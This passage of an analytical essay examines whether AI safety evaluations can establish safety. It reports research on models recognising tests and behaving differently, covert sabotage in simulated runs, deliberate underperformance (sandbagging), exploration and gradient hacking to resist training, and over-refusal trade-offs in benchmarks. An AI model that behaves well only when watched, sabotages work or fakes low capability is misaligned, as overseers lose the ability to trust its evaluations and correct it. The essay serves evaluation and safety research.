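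This guarantee covers a situation in which nobody has tested the agent, but it depends on knowing what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out any decision, whatever data they have.

The method also depends on knowing the AI's aim. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the official measure does. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If the observers know nothing about how the AI's measure relates to the official one, the bounds become useless. The method can therefore help someone who trusts a system's aims but doubts its judgement in new conditions. It helps much less with alignment, where people want to find out what the aims are.

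### Three hundred failures in a million

Even when real use is exactly like the tests, a clean record doesn't show that a system never fails. Suppose that each trial independently has the same probability p of failure. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

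The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, 10,000 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.03% a 95% upper bound. The true rate may be zero, but the record is also compatible with 300 failures in a million uses. Getting the bound down to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. A firm might tolerate 300 badly worded emails but not 300 deleted databases, so whether 300 failures would be acceptable depends on what they do.

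The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real uses have some feature that none of the tests had, as an invoice with Birch's code would. The tests say nothing about these cases, and in the worst case the system fails in all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%,

which is about 10,300 failures in a million uses. More tests of the same kind would shrink the first term, but even a billion of them would leave the bound at 1%.

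Santos-Grueiro ran a simulation in which the gap was far larger. Two agents moved around a small grid, and each completed 100,000 episodes under test conditions. One had a robust policy, while the other behaved well only when a certain cue was present, as it was in every test. The robust agent failed in 0.009% of the test episodes and the cue-dependent agent in 0.008%. On the usual assumptions, the cue-dependent agent's 8 failures would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. Santos-Grueiro then made the cue appear only some of the time, to represent real use. The robust agent failed in 0.024% of these episodes and the cue-dependent agent in 48.381%, more than 3,000 times that bound.

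The simulation had data from both conditions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot identify the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use, because that difference depends on the rates in both. The paper recommends that assessors limit their claims accordingly, sorting them by whether they still hold outside the test conditions, hold to a lesser degree, reverse, or remain undetermined.

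### Models that recognise tests

Tests and real use can differ for ordinary reasons. Users think of requests that evaluators didn't, and the world changes after a release. Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make the difference systematic.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also well above chance. On some benchmarks, three of the frontier models gave an average probability above 0.83 that the transcript was an evaluation. When the three disagreed about realistic tasks that also contained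 explicit signs of an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated the signs as decisive, while GPT-5.4 more often relied on the task's realism.

Some models suspect they are being tested and mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a June 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The overview also reports that Anthropic's Mythos has acted as if it recognised a test when its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

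A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". From these they calculated a direction representing the difference between the two situations. In every model, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7 on the same scale as before. Yet another model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal measure barely predicted which prompts led to the exceptions.

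Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* casts doubt on evidence from internal measurements like these. Benchmarks tend to have a rigid format, while real users write freely, so a measure that seems to detect suspicion may only be detecting layout. With partial controls for format and genre, the measures responded overwhelmingly to typical benchmark formats and did not carry over to free-form prompts. This is a serious problem for claims about what models recognise, but less so for the argument about clean records, because if a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a benchmark, its benchmark results won't carry over to real use, whether or not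 it has any notion of a test. A format problem would be easier to fix than test recognition, though, since evaluators could write their tests the way users write.

### Switching recognition off

Evaluation awareness spoils a test only if it changes what the model does. The most direct way to check this is to suppress the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research described an experiment Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of them associated with fake or suspicious content, and turned some of these features down. Turning down certain features made the model mention being tested much less and misbehave more. Hobbhahn also described experiments on models'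 written reasoning, in which removing passages about being tested made models act covertly more often and inserting such passages made them do so less often.

The unmodified models may have behaved well for reasons other than recognising the test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, note that a feature representing "this is a test" may overlap with one that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Turning down the test feature would then directly weaken refusal, even if the model's beliefs about being tested had no influence on its behaviour.

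They studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and three versions of OLMo 3, another open model. First they collected chains of thought in which the model said it might be in a test. They compared each neuron's activity in the sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the reasoning, and selected the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences. While the model answered new prompts, they held each of these neurons at its average value from the sentences that did not mention a test.

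The intervention reduced the share of answers in which the models mentioned being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons at their averages had little effect, and the main intervention did not reduce accuracy on tests of general ability. With the main intervention, QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, as the simple explanation predicts.

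But refusals fell even for answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway. Feng and colleagues estimate that written mentions of tests accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall. They then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing. The model still hardly ever mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back, so that half of the fall was a side effect of the method. The rest could reflect the model recognising tests without saying so. A drop in their internal measure of awareness would fit this explanation, though the measure is imperfect.

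Models can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models that had been deliberately trained to include type hints, a kind of Python annotation, more often when a task looked like an evaluation. The researchers repeatedly regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test was left. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like tasks than in deployment-like ones, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often. An evaluator therefore can't make a test valid just by removing every sentence in which the model mentions it. Because these models were trained to have the habit, the result doesn't show that ordinary models have similar ones.

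In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a system given a memory recognised evaluations more often and scored higher on safety. Memory might affect safety in other ways too, so recognition may not explain the whole improvement.

### How large is the effect?

Several results suggest that evaluation awareness, or at least stating it, often matters little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted and removed statements such as "this may be a test" in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how openly models acknowledge, in their reasoning, a hint from the user and a hint from a tool. In 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of the chains of thought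 treated the exchange as an evaluation under any condition. Those cases did not account for the difference between the two kinds of hint, which grew slightly in some models when they were excluded.

Recognising a test may make a model look less safe as well as safer. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that recognise a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. When researchers steered various models towards or away from recognising tests, the size and even the direction of the change in behaviour varied between models. An assessor therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

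Lynch and colleagues report 20 simulated runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro could sabotage an AI experiment. In 12 of them, its output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, more than for any other model they tested. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. If it had behaved better when it suspected a test, covert sabotage should have been less common in the 12 runs, but it was slightly more common. The samples are too small to show much, with 95% confidence intervals of about 32% to 81% for runs with stated suspicion and about 22% to 78% for runs without it. Lynch and colleagues also can't rule out that Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment and often mentioned an evaluation for the same reason, that it recognised the scenario as a test.

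Most of this evidence concerns what models write, and the experiments with neurons and type hints suggest that their writing is a poor guide to what they recognise. Even if stated awareness has only small effects, unstated awareness could have large effects or none. An assessor who sees a clean record and no mention of testing has some reason for confidence, but less than the 3/n bound suggests, because nobody has established that the model would act the same way in real use.

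### Capability tests and deliberate failure

People in the field often trust capability tests more than alignment tests, because evaluators can train a model on a task before testing whether it can do it. Suppose they want to know whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons. They randomly split a set of questions in half, fine-tune the model on one half with the correct answers, and test it on the other. If the model has been holding back, the training should stop this, since it penalises every wrong answer. To keep holding back, the model would have to arrange its own processing so that the training failed to improve its answers, which researchers call gradient hacking. This seems very difficult, because the model would need to predict in detail how training would change it.

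This approach doesn't work for alignment, because evaluators who trained a model to behave well and then observed good behaviour would learn about the training rather than the model's original propensities. They have to test the model as it is, but a badly aligned model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well until it ends. Evaluators sometimes use "honeypots", situations where a model appears to have a chance to do harm undetected. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these can expose misalignment when a model takes the harmful option, but can't provide robust evidence of alignment when it doesn't.

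Success on a capability test is hard to fake, although a model that has memorised the answers may look more capable than it is. On tests for dangerous capabilities, however, failure is the reassuring result, and any system that can do a task can also fail at it on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. This matters a great deal to assessors who call a model safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If sandbagging could be ruled out, that argument would work whatever the model's aims are.

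*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that underperformed after their prompts led them to reason about the evaluation and its consequences. The researchers replaced the models' reasoning in 2,419 samples with reasoning that did not mention the evaluation. In 2,402 of them (99.3%), the original reasoning had explicitly discussed the evaluation and the replacement restored correct performance. The models were therefore able to do the tasks despite their low scores.

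Stated awareness seems to have mattered far more here than in the experiment on refusals, where it explained at most a tenth of the change. This may be because these models worked out in writing which answer to give, whereas a model can refuse a harmful request without much reasoning. The prompts were designed to make the models underperform, so the result doesn't show how often models do so without such prompts. These models also revealed in their reasoning that they were underperforming deliberately, so an evaluator who read it would not have mistaken the low scores for inability.

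Fine-tuning on correct answers is a good defence against sandbagging, but only when evaluators have correct answers. Otherwise, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones. A model could defeat this by never making a successful attempt, which would leave nothing to reward. This is called exploration hacking, and it requires much less of a model than gradient hacking does. Barnett and Thiergart expect the lack of correct examples to become a serious problem as models surpass human experts. For instance, evaluators can train a model on known types of software vulnerability, but they have no examples of undiscovered types. If the model doesn't find any new types, that is weak evidence that it can't.

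## Whether a safety score measures safety

A score can mislead even if the system behaved naturally in the test and would behave the same way in use. Somebody has to decide which answers count as safe, how to add them up and what to call the total. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea because they needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several features of a test that bear on it, including these four:

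- A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the quality. A safety benchmark made up of questions about weapons lacks it, because it leaves out agents that delete a user's files.
- It has convergent validity if its results agree with other tests of the same quality, as when two jailbreak tests put models in roughly the same order.
- It has discriminant validity if its results don't track tests of something else. A bias test that ranks models exactly as a reasoning test does is probably measuring reasoning.
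- It has predictive validity if its results forecast what happens in real use, so that models with good scores for medical safety give patients less dangerous advice.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that benchmarks predict real-world behaviour well. They cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since models with worse benchmark results might have given many more such answers.

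### The same answers, two verdicts

Suppose evaluators send two models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Model A refuses all 200. Model B refuses 90 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. If "safe" means refusing harmful requests, A scores higher, at 100% to B's 90%. But if it also means not obstructing legitimate use, B scores higher on the same responses, because it handled 190 requests correctly and A only 100.

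Let c be how many times worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. On this test A's mistakes cost 100 and B's cost 10c, so A is better only if c is above 10. Real users may send a different mix. If a share q of their requests is harmful, A is better only if

0.1 · q · c > 1 − q.

When one request in a hundred is harmful, c has to exceed 990. That might be reasonable for instructions for making a nerve agent, but surely not for rude jokes. The 0.1 comes from the test, and q can come from usage data, but c is a judgement about how bad two outcomes are and can't be found in any transcript.

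Some refusals do harm, for example when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. This remains a problem even if safety is defined separately from usefulness, which is a coherent way to use the word and would make a system that refuses every request perfectly safe but useless. *OR-Bench* (2024) measures refusals of toxic requests and of harmless ones separately. Claude 3 refused more of the harmless requests than other models of its time, and Claude 3.5 refused far fewer than Claude 3.

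Model A has a close relative in real benchmarking, which Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found in R-Judge. In this benchmark, models read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of a model's "unsafe" labels are correct, and how many of the unsafe records it catches. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

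F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones, the program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### What reviewers found in the benchmarks

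*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 143 (68%), the model replies once to a single message, which is not how people use AI in most high-stakes settings. Pass rates were the main or only measure in 166 (79%). Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity thresholds.

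Yu and colleagues describe a benchmark's safety score as a proxy of a proxy. Developers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number. Halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm its users encounter, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative rather than exact.

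These figures show that most developers haven't given users much reason to read a score as a measure of safety. The scores may still be right, because a definition can be sensible without citing a regulation, and a single-turn test may be fine for a system that answers single questions.

Safety is hard to measure partly because people disagree about the concepts. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, and "harmlessness" is one of their examples. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and one problem that came up was getting human raters to agree on safety concepts. Five is a small sample, but if raters can't agree on whether an answer is harmful, the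 score depends partly on who does the rating.

### An audit of HELM Safety and HarmBench

HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) checked whether part of that score measures a single quality, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the benchmarks looked as if they might, but in three of them models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to study. The paper therefore concentrated on the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%, using results from 81 models on 398 items.

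If one tendency explains the results, then a single number for each model, together with the properties of each item, should predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues extended the standard ability-and-difficulty formula from human testing to d abilities:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + … + a_d(θ_d − b_d)).

Stewart and colleagues fitted several versions to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with a longer piece of context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reached about 77%. Ability on the first two types correlated at 0.785 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), while ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. They point out that whether a model reproduces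 a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with a tendency to refuse.

Mixing the types can also distort comparisons between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the single score, the two groups still differed on 13 items. Matching the models separately on each type left only one such item, though this method may also hide some real differences.

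The copyright items seem to cause much of the problem. With them removed, using two abilities instead of one raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. This small improvement is probably real, since it appeared in all five random splits. The audit is therefore strong evidence against reading the HarmBench score as a pure measure of refusal, but much weaker evidence that no tendency to refuse exists.

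### Whether safety tests agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at convergent and discriminant validity on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They then excluded eight because of too little variation or formatting problems. If the labels were right, two refusal benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a refusal benchmark and a reasoning benchmark would.

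Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly, though often no more so than benchmarks for different capabilities. Safety benchmarks agreed less, and correlations between those with the same label, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, were often close to zero or negative. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

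BBQ, a benchmark for bias, shows that a benchmark's label can misdescribe what it measures. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also be bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model.

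Safety tests for agents also rank models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares how four benchmarks rank 12 models. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It came last at recognising safe records in R-Judge and second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data that its tools return. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have come first partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed.

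Disagreement like this doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because they test different behaviours. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. Such a composite can be legitimate, but somebody has to choose its parts and their weights.

### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. They collected the results of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks and found the single dimension along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They used each model's position on this dimension as its capability score, then checked how well that score predicted the models' ranking on each safety benchmark.

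Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had one of 0.81. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.675 on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the rise in these scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On other tests, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.43 for three jailbreak tests, and the correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer.

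If scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, the test adds little information beyond what a general exam would give. It may still measure safety, because capability may make a model safer in some respects. For example, a model has to know some medicine to avoid giving dangerous medical advice.

Desai and colleagues later found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on how a benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, models' balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated at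 only 0.16.

The measured correlation between capability and safety scores also depends on which models are tested. In Wang and colleagues' first 21 models, more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. In a larger set of 40 it was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show that the relation had changed. There is no good reason to expect one general relation between safety scores and capability, so developers need to check it for each test, formula and generation of models.

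### What imperfect scores are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this. A flawed safety score might still put models in a useful order, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows who is heavier. Stewart and colleagues concede that a composite score can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

Some results support the defenders of safety scores. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test that used different prompts and scoring. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between the two tests across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is a reason to trust them as measures of that compliance, but not of safety in general.

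*Pressure Reveals Character* found that one common factor accounted for most of the variation in its alignment scores. It also reports a correlation of 0.84 between its automated judge's scores and human raters' scores for 50 scenarios, but the judge and the raters often gave different reasons and rarely identified the same faults. The common factor may be partly an effect of the method, because the same judge scored all 37 behaviours on the same scale, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by language models tend to agree with each other whatever their subject.

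*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports much less agreement among a more varied set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107 across OpenAI's models. The largest common component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

But they also ran an experiment, which is the best evidence on the defenders' side. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but devoted 5% of one model's training to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently. In another version, the conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations about other subjects. It would be odd for so many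 scores to rise together if each evaluation measured only its own quirks. The shared quality could be good character or skill at writing answers that graders like.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result supports a low rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. This outcome is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so the test helps distinguish the two rates. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can support claims about common harms but not rare ones. Like the 3/n bound, the calculation assumes that the prompts represent real use. The rate also depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge will call more answers harmful.

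Developers can also build better tests. Yu and colleagues made a benchmark for how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took the frequency of each problem from survey data, based severity on an existing clinical scale, and included conversations in which the risk emerges gradually. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of replies from each of two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, fell below the standard for "good". Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That makes the OpenAI model less safe if "safe" refers to total harm, but not necessarily if it refers to a typical conversation, and the benchmark can't settle which meaning to use.

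### Choosing a definition

Following measurement theory, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) distinguishes a broad background concept, its explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, separates conceptual debates about whether the definition fits the concept from operational debates about whether the instrument fits the definition. Much of the evidence from the audits is operational, and developers can act on it by replacing items that every model passes, scoring copyright separately and dropping F1 where it rewards a program that always gives the same answer.

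Suppose they fix all of that and adopt an explicit definition D, which says exactly which recorded answers make a system safe. Write V_D(x) for the verdict on system x under that definition. Then

if M(x) = M(y), V_D(x) = V_D(y).

The determination thesis, that measured capabilities and behaviour settle whether a system is safe, is true for recorded behaviour under a single definition of safety, but only because the definition includes a rule for turning the record into a verdict. If the definition also covers untested behaviour, the thesis fails, because more than one kind of system could have produced the same clean record. Assessors who use different definitions can also reach different verdicts on the same system. Better definitions therefore make a limited version of the thesis true, but shift the disagreement to which definition to use.

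That choice isn't arbitrary, because evidence can show that a definition rewards something nobody wanted, such as incompetence, or leaves out a harm everyone cares about. But two well-informed assessors can still weigh mistakes differently. On the 200 test requests, an assessor who thinks answering a harmful request is 5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one should prefer Model B, while one who thinks it is 50 times as bad should prefer Model A.

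Evaluators could avoid arguing over how to weight the two kinds of error by publishing both error rates and letting readers apply their own weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly recommends reporting capability, robustness and governance separately instead of merging them into one safety score. But releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, so whoever makes it has to choose a weighting, even if they never write it down.

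## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its setting

Two assessors can agree on a definition of safety and on every test result, and still disagree about whether a model is safe because they have different uses in mind. In the example of the two invoice programs, the same mistake took up a few minutes of a clerk's time at one firm and could have cost the other its savings. If language models are like this, a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless it says where the model will be used.

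### Facts that a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email may contain only a request to open an attachment about a project with an urgent deadline, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The criminal's email is harmful because of the attachment, which is not part of the model's input.

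Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and for what.
2. The model usually lacks this information, and someone who means harm can withhold it.
3. Without this information, a model can prevent the harmful uses only by refusing the harmless ones too.
4. Therefore, changing the model will not prevent most misuse, and the main defences have to be elsewhere.

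The best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore get accurate news summaries from a model that never writes anything false, and add the misleading context separately. They also apply the argument to biological weapons, since most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. To guarantee that it never helped one, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

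The email example is the most convincing, because an honest request and a criminal one can be identical. The biological example is weaker, because few people have an innocent reason to ask certain questions about pathogens, and a model could refuse those without refusing all of biology. Narayanan and Kapoor are also reassured by how hard the laboratory work is, but this is less reassuring now that Claude Mythos 5.1 has outscored human experts on virology questions.

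Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The essay originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. After a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, they reclassified this as an example of their rule. But they added that many developers reasonably choose to refuse all requests for nudes, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

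### O'Keefe's reply

That concession is close to the position Cullen O'Keefe took in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe argues that some interventions belong at the level of the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful.

Someone can hold this view and accept that harm depends on context and that models often can't see that context. The dispute is about the third and fourth steps. A developer who makes a model refuse a whole category of requests also blocks the harmless ones, but this may be worth it if the harm is severe enough and few enough people have innocent reasons for asking. That judgement can differ for emails, nude images and nerve agents.

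The best example for O'Keefe's side came a year later in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes an attempt to make a model safer by filtering texts on dangerous biology out of its training data. Earlier safeguards for models with downloadable weights mostly failed after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to a summary by Christ Church, Oxford, the filtered model resisted training on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons, a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Filtering requires no information about the user's purpose, and anyone who copies the weights gets a model with the same gap in its knowledge.

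Even this safeguard depends partly on the setting. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The same weights are therefore safer on a computer without access to such information than in a product that can search for it.

Developers can also challenge the third step by looking for something between full help and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to make the answer safe instead of deciding whether the user deserves one. A model might explain in general terms how a virus spreads but leave out details that would help somebody grow it. This seems promising for biology and cybersecurity, where a vaguer answer is often still useful. It would do little about phishing, because the criminal needs only a harmless email.

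*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) instead proposes supplying the missing facts by verifying users before showing them outputs that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos. If this works, it weakens the second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but supports their conclusion, because the checks on users take place outside the model.

Their argument is weaker against claims about how a model would behave of its own accord. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes "trustworthiness arguments", which are meant to show that a system would not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it had a clear opportunity. Such a system would need less supervision. One property the paper lists is acting on the preferences of a particular person or group, but a system that faithfully did this for a hospital would also do it for a gang. A trustworthiness argument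 must also show that the property will last throughout the system's use, even though rare events or new conditions may undermine it.

The titles of the two essays sound like a flat contradiction, but O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene. Good brakes are part of a car, and it makes sense to improve them, although the car's safety also depends on the road and the driver. To get a verdict on a model alone, an assessor would need something stronger. Let R be the set of settings that a model m could realistically end up in. Then

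m is safe without qualification if m is safe in s for every setting s in R.

A chess program passes easily because it would not help a bioterrorist in any setting. Passing is much harder for a capable general-purpose model and depends on R. If the developer publishes the weights, R expands to include the computer of anyone who wants them.

Some safety engineers reject even this limited way of talking about safe models. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, holds that a component can be reliable but only the wider system can be safe. In aviation, for example, a model may give a poor weather forecast without endangering anyone if the rest of the system stops bad forecasts from causing accidents. A safe system can therefore contain an unreliable model, but the model's reliability still matters because the other defences can fail.

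### One model in four settings

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect of the setting can be. Suppose a model can break into 60% of the computer systems in a standard test, and this score stays the same throughout. The expected harm per year is

H = A · u · w · 0.6 · L.

Here A is the number of attempted attacks, and u is the share of them in which the model helps despite any safeguards. w is the share of targets that are as weakly defended as those in the test, and L is the loss from each successful attack. A simplifying assumption is that the model never succeeds against better-defended targets.

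| Setting | Calculation (invented numbers) | Expected harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product with filters and monitoring | 10,000 × 1% × 10% × 60% × $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Freely downloadable weights | 10,000 × 100% × 10% × 60% × $100,000 | $60 million |
| Isolated laboratory | 0.01% chance of escape or theft × $60 million | $6,000 |
| Agent with privileged access in one company | 50 × 10% × 100% × 60% × $2 million | $6 million |

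In the first setting, the developer runs the model on its own computers, filters requests and closes suspicious accounts, so only 1% of attackers get any help. Once people can download the weights, these defences disappear. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that the developer typically can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, and that a skilled user can often remove its refusal training with moderate effort. The original model's refusal rate would then be weak evidence of how the attackers' version behaves.

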